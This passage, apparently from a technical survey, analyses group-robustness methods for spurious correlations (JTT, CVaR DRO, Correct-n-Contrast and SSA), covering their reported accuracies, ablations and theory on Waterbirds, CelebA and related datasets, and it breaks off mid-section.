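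Liu and colleagues have reported three different averages for the share of the gap closed. Their conference abstract gives 85%, and the revised paper gives 75%, which is the average of the four shares in the table. Their conference talk gave 73%, which follows from an earlier set of results in which JTT scored slightly lower on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and ERM scored higher on CivilComments. Neither set of results gives 85%, so 75% is the figure to use.

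Even the 75% figure depends on which runs are compared. Just Train Twice takes its group DRO scores on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI from Sagawa and colleagues, but its ERM scores come from new runs. On Waterbirds, JTT would close 83% of the gap if the ERM score were the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, but only 20% if it were the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues reached by tuning plain ERM.

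The 95% result on CivilComments is less impressive than it looks because group DRO is a weak reference point there. Group DRO cannot handle the 16 overlapping groups used for testing, so Liu and colleagues trained it on the four coarse groups. They also note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

JTT's weakest result of the four is on MultiNLI, where it raises worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points. When Li and colleagues re-ran it, they got 68.1%, almost no gain. The worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, makes up only 2.2% of the MultiNLI error set.

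JTT's average accuracy is lower than ERM's on all four datasets, by a mean of 4.2 points. The largest drop is on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%, where group DRO reaches 92.9%. JTT's average accuracy is also below group DRO's on MultiNLI (78.6% versus 81.4%), but above it on CivilComments (91.1% versus 88.9%).

All of these gains depend on using validation group labels to choose the settings. When *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tuned JTT by overall validation accuracy instead, JTT outperformed ERM on only one of four datasets, a simple digit task.

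### Why the majority examples in the error set help

Over half of the Waterbirds error set comes from the majority groups. If JTT worked only by finding examples that break the spurious correlation, these images would be a contamination, and removing them should help. Liu and colleagues tested this and related changes to the error set on Waterbirds:

| Examples that JTT upweights | Worst-group accuracy |
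|---|---|
| The error set, unchanged | 86.7% |
| Each example swapped for a random one from the same group | 86% |
| The error set without waterbirds on water | 80.7% |
| All true minority examples, and nothing else | 75.9% |

The bottom row is the most surprising. Using the true group labels to upweight exactly the examples that break the correlation does 10.8 points worse than using JTT's much less accurate guess at which examples those are.

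Liu and colleagues suggest class imbalance as the explanation. Waterbirds are only 23% of the training set, so "landbird" is the safer prediction when an image is ambiguous. Upweighting both minority groups by the same factor leaves waterbirds at 23%, because each minority group is 5% of its class and so both classes grow in the same proportion. In JTT's error set, however, 185 of the 257 images are waterbirds, and upweighting the error set by 100 raises waterbirds to 64% of the data.

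The same pattern is stronger on CelebA, where upweighting the true minority groups gave 57.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.1% for JTT. The two minority groups are 1,387 blond men and 71,629 non-blond women, so a larger upweighting factor makes blond hair rarer, reducing its share of the data from 15% towards 2%.

The published precision, recall and enrichment figures suggest that the rarer class makes up most of JTT's error set on all three two-class datasets. The last two columns of this table are derived and approximate. The CivilComments row also depends on the assumption that the first model treats toxic comments that mention no identity much like those that do.

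| Dataset | Rarer class | Share of training set | Share of error set | Share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds | 23% | 72% | 64% |
| CelebA | Blond | 15% | 86% | 72% |
| CivilComments | Toxic | 11% | 96% | 42% |

On CivilComments, the error set is nearly identical to the toxic class. It contains 96.9% of the worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians, and the enrichment of toxic comments is about 8.5 for all eight identities. The first model predicts "non-toxic" almost every time. Upweighting its errors by a factor of 6 brings the two classes close to balance, which would explain why plain class balancing does about as well.

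Class balance isn't the whole explanation on Waterbirds, though. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set causes a 6-point drop, and the backgrounds may be part of the reason. With the factor still at 100, the upweighted set would have 1,057 waterbirds and 6,916 landbirds on water, against 4,907 waterbirds and 3,894 landbirds on land. Only 13% of the birds on water would be waterbirds, compared with 56% of those on land. The background would again be a useful cue, but water would now suggest a landbird. A smaller factor might avoid some of this. Liu and colleagues raise the same caution about a similar test, in which they removed all majority examples but kept the settings they had tuned for the full error set.

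The best fixed weighting that uses true group labels balances class and background together. Sagawa and colleagues did this by sampling every group equally often, and reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. JTT comes within 1.3 and 2.2 points of those scores without group labels on the training set. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), and Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasized the rare group. Equal sampling draws each entailed pair with a negation word 44 times as often as a pair from the largest group. JTT's factor of 6 is much smaller, which may be why it avoids this failure.

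Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by just 0.7 points, so on Waterbirds the number of images from each group seems to matter, rather than which images they are. In a further test, Liu and colleagues replaced the majority images in the error set with random majority images, and worst-group accuracy fell considerably. This is compatible with the first result, because the second swap did not preserve class and so changed how many images came from each group. Most majority images are landbirds on land, so a random draw of 140 would contain about 32 waterbirds, instead of the 136 in the error set. The same kind of swap among the minority images, which would leave about 27 waterbirds on land instead of 49, reduced accuracy less.

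In their talk, Liu and colleagues showed that the images of waterbirds on water that the first model misclassifies tend to show little water, while the ones it gets right show an obvious lake or sea. This plausibly explains why the misclassified images end up in the error set. But if the lack of visible water were also why they help, swapping them for images of waterbirds on obvious water should have hurt more than it did.

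*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces POTER, a method that does use such differences between images. It computes a separate weight for each example, whereas JTT uses one weight for all errors and another for everything else. POTER gives high weights to most minority images, and also to majority images whose background is hard to classify as land or water. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it has the highest worst-group accuracy among the compared methods that use group labels only for validation, and it does not need a separate first stage.

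These tests suggest that a group proxy can include majority examples by mistake without doing much harm. Kumar came to a similar view after flagging about twice as many Waterbirds images as there are true minority examples and still keeping most of the gain. In JTT's results, some of the apparent mistakes even help. They help because they come from the rarer class, however, and a proxy that wrongly flagged 136 landbirds on land would not have that advantage.

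### CVaR DRO and the trouble with a changing set

CVaR DRO also upweights hard examples without group labels, but it has no first model. At every step it minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples that currently have the highest loss. (CVaR stands for *conditional value at risk*, and the conference abstract for JTT calls the method "joint DRO".) The objective is

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta, \alpha) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i(\theta) \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1, \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

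Without the upper limit on $q_i$, all the weight would go to the single example with the highest loss. With the limit, the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss share the weight equally, and the rest get none.

This objective is attractive because it bounds the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Spreading the weight evenly over such a group of $n_g$ examples gives each one $1/n_g$, which is within the limit. The group's average loss is therefore one of the values that the maximum ranges over, so it cannot exceed $J_{\text{CVaR}}$. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest group, a low CVaR loss means a low loss on every group, even if the groups are unknown.

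On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and selected 0.2. This corresponds to 959 images, so the guarantee covers only the two majority groups and not the minority groups that needed it. Covering waterbirds on land would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.012, which they did not try. On CelebA, they did try the smallest group's share of the data, 0.00852, and selected it.

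Such a small $\alpha$ also weakens the theoretical guarantee for computing the objective in batches. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, made the objective practical for large datasets by computing it on one batch at a time, which is nearly the same as training on the few highest losses in each batch. In a batch of 128 images, an $\alpha$ of 0.00852 covers about one image. Their bound on the error from using batches shrinks as $\alpha$ times the batch size grows. Here that product is about 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, although in their experiments the error became negligible with batches as small as 10.

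Liu and colleagues tracked the hard set, the examples that CVaR DRO upweights, during training. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the hard set, compared with a steady 19% of JTT's error set. At some points the hard set contained as few as 20% of all waterbirds on land, while JTT's error set contained nearly 90%. On CelebA, the hard set had a slightly higher proportion of blond men than JTT's error set, but it was about a tenth of the size and included only 13% of all blond men. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the hard set declined steadily during training.

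The swings on Waterbirds are consistent with the method repeatedly undoing its own progress. As the model learns to recognise waterbirds on land, their losses fall and they drop out of the hard set, which reduces their weight to zero. The model can then return to relying on the background, and their losses rise until they re-enter the set. In JTT, an example keeps its extra weight after the model has learned it, and examples outside the error set always have a weight of one.

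To test whether the changing set was responsible, Liu and colleagues made JTT behave more like CVaR DRO. They started with the error set from a first model trained for 50 epochs, then replaced it every $K$ epochs with the final model's current errors. They re-tuned the other settings for each value of $K$.

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
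| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Updating the error set every 10 or 20 epochs removes most or all of the gain over ERM's 72.6%. Updating it every 30 epochs does no harm, and updating it every 50 gives a higher score than standard JTT's 86.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical, but these results suggest that it only needs to stay the same long enough for the model to learn from it.

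CVaR DRO is also sensitive to bad data, because mislabelled and atypical examples tend to have the highest losses. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that CVaR DRO was less accurate than ERM on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and that its test accuracy fluctuated during training. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, discarding the 200 with the highest ERM loss in each of five rounds, and CVaR DRO became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned dataset, ERM was barely affected but CVaR DRO became much worse again. They propose ignoring a small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each step. JTT has no such filter. An early-stopped first model will usually misclassify a landbird labelled "waterbird", and JTT then repeats the wrong label 100 times in every epoch.

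## Correct-n-Contrast: contrasting examples by class and inferred attribute

In JTT's second stage, the first model's errors only affect how often each image appears. CnC uses the first model to choose which images to compare when training the second model. This training, called *contrastive learning*, compares the images' *representations*, the vectors of numbers in the network's last hidden layer from which the final layer computes a score for each class. The second model learns to give similar representations to a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land, and dissimilar ones to a waterbird and a landbird that share a background.

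### The prediction as a background label

CnC uses the first model's prediction, $\hat y$, as a stand-in for the missing background label.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to get this prediction. One takes the class with the highest output score, as JTT does. The other compresses the first model's representation of each training image to two dimensions and groups the results into as many clusters as there are classes. It then assigns a class to each cluster, choosing the assignment that agrees best with the training labels.

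If the labels are known and there are two classes, the output predictions contain the same information as JTT's error set, because $\hat y$ is the other class for images in the set and equals $y$ for the rest. If both methods used the same first model and its output predictions, they would differ only in the second stage. With more classes, the prediction also shows which wrong class the model chose, which is a clue to the colour on coloured digits.

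However, the published CnC results all use clusters. Zhang and colleagues found that clustering gave comparable or better worst-group accuracy on the validation set. In their plots of the Waterbirds training images, the clusters also matched the true backgrounds more closely than the output predictions did. CnC's lead over JTT may therefore come partly from a better proxy for the groups.

### Building a batch

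For each *anchor*, an example with class $y$ and prediction $\hat y$, CnC draws two sets of other examples:

- $M$ *positives*, which have the same class but a different prediction;
- $N$ *negatives*, which have a different class but the same prediction.

If the anchor is a waterbird on water and the predictions match the backgrounds exactly, the positives are waterbirds on land and the negatives are landbirds on water. Because the anchor shares its background with the negatives but not the positives, the network has to use the bird itself to match the anchor to its positives and separate it from its negatives.

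CnC also makes each batch *two-sided*. It takes the first positive as a second anchor and compares it with the original anchor's group and with a new set of negatives. On Waterbirds, $M$ and $N$ are both 17, so a batch has 68 images:

| Role in the batch | Class | Prediction | Group, if the prediction is right | Training images in that group | Images in batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First anchor, and positives for the second | Waterbird | Waterbird | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 17 |
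| Positives for the first anchor, including the second anchor | Waterbird | Landbird | Waterbird on land | 56 | 17 |
| Negatives for the first anchor | Landbird | Waterbird | Landbird on water | 184 | 17 |
| Negatives for the second anchor | Landbird | Landbird | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 17 |

When the anchor is a landbird, the groups change roles but their sizes stay the same, so each inferred group always supplies a quarter of the batch. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but would make up 25% of every batch. CnC therefore balances the groups as well as contrasting them, and the balancing alone could account for a good part of its gain, since Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% just by sampling the true groups equally.

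The quality of a CnC batch depends on the predictions used to build it. JTT's error set contains about 185 waterbirds, 136 of them on water. If CnC drew its positives from those 185 images, about 12 of the 17 would have the same background as a waterbird anchor on water. Matching the anchor to those 12 would not discourage the model from using the background. Unlike JTT, CnC gains little from the extra waterbirds, because its batches already balance the classes. The negatives would contain far fewer mistakes, with about 16 of 17 on water.

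### The loss, worked through

Let $z$ be the anchor's representation, $z_m^+$ that of positive $m$ and $z_n^-$ that of negative $n$, all scaled to length one. The product $z^\top z_m^+$ is then the cosine similarity of two images, which runs from −1 to 1. The *supervised contrastive loss* for the anchor is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{\exp(z^\top z_m^+/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp(z^\top z_k^+/\tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z^\top z_n^-/\tau)}$$

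The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how much a difference in similarity matters. A small value makes the loss react strongly to modest differences.

Consider one waterbird on water, with a single positive (a waterbird on land) and a single negative (a landbird on water). An encoder that mostly represents the background might give the positive a similarity of 0.2 and the negative 0.8. With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is

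$$-\log\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{8}} = -\log\frac{7.4}{7.4 + 2981} \approx 6.0$$

If training raises the positive's similarity to 0.9 and lowers the negative's to 0.1, the loss becomes $-\log\big(e^{9}/(e^{9}+e^{1})\big) \approx 0.0003$. The gradient is also close to zero, so training concentrates on pairs that the network still gets wrong. At $\tau = 0.05$, the value used for CelebA, the first case would have a loss of 12.

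With 17 positives and 17 negatives at those same similarities, both losses are higher by $\log 17 \approx 2.8$, because all the positives appear in the denominator. The difference between the good and bad encoders' losses stays the same.

For a two-sided batch, CnC adds the losses of the two anchors. It then combines the result with ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the images in the batch:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

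Zhang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.75$ on every dataset. Both terms update the *encoder*, the layers that produce the representation, while only cross-entropy updates the final layer. On Waterbirds, they summed the gradients from 32 batches before each update, so each step used 2,176 images, many of them repeats. After training, the second model classifies images without the first model or comparison images.

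### Results against JTT and group DRO

The table shows the test accuracies Zhang and colleagues reported, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. The coloured digits are the five-class version with 99.5% correlation.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | CnC | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6 / 97.3 | 83.8 / 89.3 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 89.9 / 92.0 |
| CelebA | 47.7 / 94.9 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 88.9 / 93.9 |
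| Coloured digits | 0.0 / 20.1 | 74.5 / 90.2 | 77.4 / 90.9 | 78.5 / 90.6 |
| CivilComments | 58.6 / 92.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 68.9 / 81.7 | 69.8 / 89.0 |

CnC has higher worst-group and average accuracy than JTT on the three image datasets. On CelebA, it nearly matches group DRO's worst-group accuracy without using any training group labels, though its average accuracy is 4 points lower. Averaged over the four datasets, CnC's worst-group accuracy is 3.6 points above JTT's and 0.9 points below group DRO's.

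CnC's lead over JTT on Waterbirds depends on which JTT result is used. Against the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reported, CnC leads by 1.8 points instead of 4.7. On CelebA, it leads by more than 7 points with either JTT result.

CivilComments is the exception, where CnC's worst-group accuracy is 0.4 points below JTT's, well within the noise, but its average accuracy is 9.4 points lower. About 89% of the comments are non-toxic, so always predicting "non-toxic" would give a higher average than CnC's 81.7%, although worst-group accuracy would be zero. Equal sampling of the inferred groups may be part of the cause, since it would make half of every batch toxic. The proxy is also too coarse for this dataset, because two clusters cannot separate eight overlapping identities. Zhang and colleagues do not test either explanation. Their appendix mentions only one run on CivilComments, even though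 their results table gives a standard deviation.

The Correct-n-Contrast paper does not test CnC on MultiNLI, and the pairing rule does not suit that dataset well, because the first model predicts one of three classes while the spurious attribute has only two values. For example, if the first model predicts "neutral" for one neutral sentence pair and "entailment" for another, CnC would treat them as differing in the spurious attribute, although most likely neither contains a negation word. A prediction of "contradiction" is also a weak sign of negation, because 84% of the real contradictions in the training set contain none of the four negation words. Many of CnC's positives would therefore have the same attribute value as the anchor. The balanced batches might still help, but JTT's small gain on MultiNLI gives little reason to expect a large one from CnC.

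CnC also takes longer to train. On a single GPU, the two stages took 1.5 and 1.8 hours on Waterbirds, 3 and 32 hours on CelebA, and 3 and 38 hours on CivilComments. Contrastive training takes less compute when it updates only a small adapter on top of a frozen network.

### What the true attribute labels would add

Zhang and colleagues also ran CnC with the true spurious attribute in place of the first model's predictions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.1% on Waterbirds, from 88.8% to 89.2% on CelebA and from 77.4% to 80.6% on coloured digits. Relying on the imperfect predictions therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on Waterbirds and CelebA. The gap in average accuracy on CelebA was larger, at 89.9% with the predictions and 92.6% with the true attribute.

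With these labels, CnC scored 0.9 points higher than group DRO on average across the three datasets. Most of that difference comes from coloured digits, where CnC led by 2.1 points and group DRO's standard deviation was 4.5. On Waterbirds and CelebA, CnC led by 0.2 and 0.3 points. These results are too close to show that CnC is better than group DRO when group labels are available.

A fair comparison of the contrastive loss with upweighting requires CnC and JTT to use the same proxy. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only on coloured digits, where CnC led by 2.2 points with perfect attribute labels and by more when they added noise to the labels.

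### Which parts of the procedure matter

Ordinary supervised contrastive learning chooses positives and negatives by class alone. On Waterbirds, 95% of a waterbird's positives would then be on water and 95% of its negatives would be landbirds on land. A network could satisfy the loss by comparing backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues tested this version and two others that change only how CnC picks negatives:

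| How the method picks examples | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnC's rule | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| Negatives need only the same prediction | 86.1% | 93.6% | 75.0% | 88.2% |
| Negatives need only a different class | 82.2% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| Positives and negatives by class alone | 62.3% | 96.8% | 61.5% | 90.4% |

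Contrasting examples by class alone gives 62.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, no better than ERM's 62.6%. Contrastive learning alone therefore does not keep the model from relying on the background, and the benefit depends on using the first model's predictions to choose the examples.

The second row is surprising because if negatives need only share the anchor's prediction, most of them will belong to the anchor's own class. For a waterbird on water, a perfect proxy would make about 85% of the "negatives" waterbirds on water too, so the loss would push apart images of the same class. The model still reached 86.1% on Waterbirds, perhaps because the cross-entropy term kept the classes separate. On CelebA, the same change lowered the score by almost 14 points, and results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 5.9 points).

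Three further changes, tested only on Waterbirds, each lowered worst-group accuracy:

| Change to CnC | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| One-sided batches | 85.2% | 90.1% |
| Train the encoder first, then the final layer | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| Add a projection head | 82.4% | 88.7% |

A *projection head* is a small extra network between the encoder and the contrastive loss. Contrastive methods often include one so that the encoder keeps details, such as colour, that the loss would otherwise train it to discard. CnC is meant to discard such details, so it applies the loss directly to the encoder's output. The 6-point drop with a projection head fits that reasoning.

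The result for one-sided batches is less certain, because its standard deviation of 3.6 points is larger than the drop.

In the version with separate training, Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder with the contrastive loss, froze it, and then trained the final layer with cross-entropy. When they left the encoder unfrozen in the second step, cross-entropy on the original data undid the contrastive training, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy became similar to ERM's.

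Correct-n-Contrast varied $\lambda$, the weight of the contrastive loss, only on coloured digits. Worst-group accuracy was between 74.2% and 77.4% for $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.9, and 70.4% at 0.2. The paper did not report a run with $\lambda = 0$, which would have kept the balanced batches and dropped the contrastive loss, so it is hard to tell how much the batches and the loss each contribute.

There is indirect evidence that the way CnC builds its batches matters a great deal. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues implemented Predictive Group Invariance (PGI), which penalises a model for giving different predictions to inferred groups of the same class. PGI reached 51.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ordinary shuffled batches, and 79.5% when they built its batches as CnC does, but using the groups PGI infers. Because PGI has no contrastive loss, the change of batches would account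 for most of the 28-point rise.

Aligning representations without regard to class works badly. *Domain-adversarial training* trains an encoder against a second network, so that the second network cannot predict from the encoder's output which of two "domains" an image comes from. Zhang and colleagues used the first model's predictions as the domains, and worst-group accuracy fell below ERM's, to 37.4% on Waterbirds and 28.1% on CelebA. A likely reason is that background and class overlap so much in the training set that removing all information about one also removes most of the information about the other. CnC avoids this conflict by aligning only images of the same class.

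### Alignment loss and the worst group

The argument for CnC is that a model will treat two groups of the same class alike if it represents them alike. *Alignment loss* measures how far it is from doing so. For two groups $g$ and $g'$ with the same class and different spurious attributes, it is the average distance between their representations:

$$\hat L_{\text{align}}(g, g') = \frac{1}{n_g\, n_{g'}} \sum_{x \in g}\; \sum_{x' \in g'} \lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x) - f_{\text{enc}}(x') \rVert$$

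Here $f_{\text{enc}}(x)$ is the encoder's output. For waterbirds, the sum runs over 1,057 × 56 = 59,192 pairs of training images. If a class has more than two groups, its alignment loss $\hat L_{\text{align}}(y)$ is the largest value over all pairs of groups.

Zhang and colleagues prove that alignment loss limits the gap between a class's worst group and its average. For any $\delta > 0$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

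$$L_{\text{worst}}(y) - L_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\le\; B\,C_1\, \hat L_{\text{align}}(y) \;+\; \max_{g}\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k_y/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

The left side is the expected loss on the worst group of class $y$ minus the expected loss on the whole class. On the right, $B$ bounds the size of the final layer's weights, $C_1$ bounds how fast the loss can change as the class scores change, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, and $k_y$ is the number of groups in the class.

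The proof starts with two groups of the same class. The difference between their average training losses equals the average difference in loss over all pairs with one image from each group. Both images in a pair have the same label, so their losses can differ only if their class scores differ. The scores come from a linear layer, which can increase the distance between two representations by a factor of at most $B$. So each pair's losses differ by at most $B\,C_1$ times the distance between the representations, and averaging that distance over all pairs gives the alignment loss. The second term in the bound allows for the difference between the training sample and new data. The gap between the worst group and the class average is a weighted average of these two-group differences, so the same bound applies to it.

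The second term is large when a group is small. For waterbirds on land, with $n_g = 56$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is $0.73\,C_2$, so even with perfect alignment the theorem would allow a gap of 73% of the largest possible loss. Reducing this to 10% would take about 2,950 images in the smallest group. The proof also uses a sampling bound that assumes the model was fixed in advance, but the encoder was trained on these same images. For Waterbirds, the theorem is better read as a reason to expect alignment to help than as a numerical guarantee.

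The bound also limits only the gap between groups of a class. A model that maps every image to the same point has no such gap and an alignment loss of zero, but it cannot tell waterbirds from landbirds. A corollary covers all classes together by dividing the overall average loss by the share of the rarest class. Waterbirds make up 23% of the data, so the average loss is multiplied by 4.3 and has to be low for the bound to be useful.

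### Testing the alignment explanation

Zhang and colleagues compared alignment loss with a second measurement, the *mutual information* between the representation $Z$ and either the class $Y$ or the spurious attribute $A$. It shows how much the representation reveals about each. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the class from the representation, and then calculated

$$\hat I(Y;Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z}\sum_{y} p(y \mid z)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid z)}{p(y)}$$

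where $p(y\mid z)$ is the regression's predicted probability and $p(y)$ is the class's share of the data. The estimate is zero if the regression can do no better than the class shares. For $\hat I(A;Z)$, the procedure is the same with the attribute in place of the class. Logistic regression is linear, so the estimate misses information that only a more complicated classifier could extract.

In ERM models trained on coloured digits, worst-group accuracy fell as the colour correlation became stronger. Alignment loss and information about colour rose, while information about the digit fell. When 99.9% of the digits had their associated colour, only CnC, out of ERM, JTT and CnC, learned representations with more information about the digit than about the colour.

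The next table gives the same measurements for the Waterbirds variants. On the test set, the maximum possible value is about 0.53 for the class and 0.69 for the background.

| Variant | Worst-group accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about class | Information about background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnC | 88.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| Negatives need only the same prediction | 86.1% | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.016 |
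| Negatives need only a different class | 82.2% | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.160 |
| Positives and negatives by class alone | 62.3% | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.484 |
| Alignment loss in place of contrastive loss | 82.3% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.327 |

In the first four rows, information about the background tracks worst-group accuracy better than alignment loss does. Accuracy falls steadily as background information rises. Alignment loss puts the second and third rows in the wrong order, and it differs by only 15% between the best and worst variants, whose accuracies are 26 points apart.

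In the most direct test, shown in the last row, Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with alignment loss itself, applied to the anchors and positives. Alignment loss fell by nearly two thirds, as intended, but the model became less accurate. Their table lists 88.9% as the worst-group accuracy and 82.3% as the average, but an average cannot be lower than the worst group. The two columns are probably swapped, since they write in the accompanying text that both accuracies are lower than CnC's. If so, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.3% and average accuracy from 90.9% to 88.9%. With the same correction, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.8% to 82.3% and average accuracy from 89.9% to 85.9%.

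Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the missing negatives, since nothing in alignment loss pushes the two classes apart. Class information in the table did fall, from 0.36 to 0.25, but background information rose from almost nothing to 0.33, even though the groups were now much closer together. This could happen if the network shrank all its representations. Halving every distance halves the alignment loss, yet a classifier with larger weights can still predict the background just as well. The theorem accounts for this through $B$, which would have to double, but comparing alignment losses alone does not.

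A later theorem includes the separation between classes explicitly. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues derive the worst-group error as

$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S - C}{2}\right)$$

in the usual case where a minority group is the worst. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. $S$ grows with the distance between groups of the same class and with the final layer's reliance on that difference. $C$ does the same for the difference between classes on the same background. If $S = 1$ and $C = 3$, the error is 16%. Reducing $S$ to zero lowers it to 7%, but if $C$ also falls to 1, the error rises to 31%. CnC's positives mainly reduce $S$ and its negatives mainly increase $C$, so this theorem fits the failure of alignment loss alone. Park and colleagues build both terms into their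 own training loss, which requires group labels.

Computing alignment loss also requires the true groups, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their theory. CnC can only align the groups it infers. If many of its positives share the anchor's background, it could align the inferred groups well but leave the real ones far apart, a case the theorem does not cover.

### High worst-group accuracy and what the representation keeps

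A model can score well on its worst group while its representation still contains the spurious attribute, because the final layer may give that information little weight. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested for this on CelebA. They froze each trained encoder, discarded its final layer and trained a new one on the original, unbalanced data. They also trained a separate linear classifier to predict gender from the frozen representation.

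| Method | Worst group, original final layer | Worst group, new final layer | Accuracy at predicting gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 36.5% | 93.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |

With a new final layer, the advantage of JTT and group DRO over ERM disappears. The result was similar when Deng and colleagues kept the original final layer and continued training the whole network with ERM for 30 epochs, which brought JTT down to 42.8% and group DRO to 42.6%. Gender is about as easy to predict from JTT's and group DRO's representations as from ERM's. Going by the training set, always guessing "female" would be right about 58% of the time.

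As Deng and colleagues point out, this does not mean that the original classifiers rely on gender. The classifiers' worst-group accuracy is real for the models as trained. The problem arises when someone reuses the encoder for another task or continues training it on skewed data.

Deng and colleagues did not test CnC, which acts on the representation more directly than JTT or group DRO. On Waterbirds, CnC's representation has 0.002 of information about the background, out of a possible 0.69, which suggests that CnC removes nearly everything a linear classifier could use. On CelebA, the representation still has 0.145 of information about gender, though this is less than half the 0.322 left by contrasting on class alone. Judging by the training counts, only about 0.06 of this is unavoidable because blond hair is itself a clue to gender. CnC's representation therefore seems to contain more about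 gender than hair colour alone would reveal.

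## Predicting the spurious attribute from a small labelled set

JTT and CnC use the group labels in the validation set only to choose settings. Those labels can also train a model to predict the spurious attribute for each training example. This model replaces the first model in JTT and CnC. In bird classification, for example, it learns to recognise the background directly, which removes the need to stop training a bird classifier at the point where its mistakes reveal the background.

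Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, introduced the method known as SSA. (Nam also led the work on Learning from Failure.)

### How SSA labels the training set

SSA starts with a group-labelled set, which is the validation set or part of it, and the training set, which has only class labels. The procedure is:

1. Split the labelled set in half. One half trains the attribute predictor and the other half validates it.
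2. Split the training set into three equal parts.
3. For each part, train a predictor on the labelled half and the other two parts, then predict the attribute of every example in the part left out.
4. Combine each predicted attribute with the known class to get a predicted group, and run group DRO on these groups.

Each predictor has two losses. For a labelled example with attribute $a$, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log \hat p(a \mid x)$. For an unlabelled example, SSA takes the attribute $\hat a$ that the predictor currently finds most likely and treats it as the label, provided the predictor is confident enough:

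$$\ell_{\text{unsup}}(x) = \begin{cases} -\log \hat p(\hat a \mid x) & \text{if } \hat p(\hat a \mid x) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.95, an image that the predictor rates 97% likely to show water gets "water" as a guessed label, or *pseudo-label*, and training pushes that probability higher. An image rated at 80% has no effect on training yet.

A confident mistake can reinforce itself because the predictor trains on its own wrong guess. The three-way split addresses this by taking each example's final label from a model that never trained on that example.

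### A separate threshold for each group

A single confidence threshold favours the majority groups. Their examples appear in more batches, so the predictor becomes confident about them sooner. These examples then pass the threshold and add to the loss, which gives the majority groups even more influence on the predictor.

SSA therefore limits how many examples each group can contribute. It keeps the threshold at 0.95 for the group with the fewest examples in the labelled half. For every other group $g$, it uses the smallest threshold $\tau_g$ that satisfies

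$$m_g + u_g(\tau_g) \;\le\; m_{\min} + u_{\min}(0.95)$$

Here $m_g$ is the number of labelled examples in group $g$, and $u_g(\tau)$ is the number of unlabelled examples that the predictor assigns to it with confidence of at least $\tau$. The subscript "min" marks the smallest group.

Suppose the labelled half has two blond men and four blond women, and the predictor assigns four unlabelled images to the blond men with confidence above 0.95. The blond men then have six examples, so only two unlabelled images can be added to the four labelled blond women. If the predictor's highest confidences for blond women are 0.999, 0.998, 0.996 and 0.99, their threshold is set just above 0.996, and only the first two images are added. A shared threshold of 0.95 would have added all four.

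Nam and colleagues published the real counts for CelebA with 5% of the validation set labelled:

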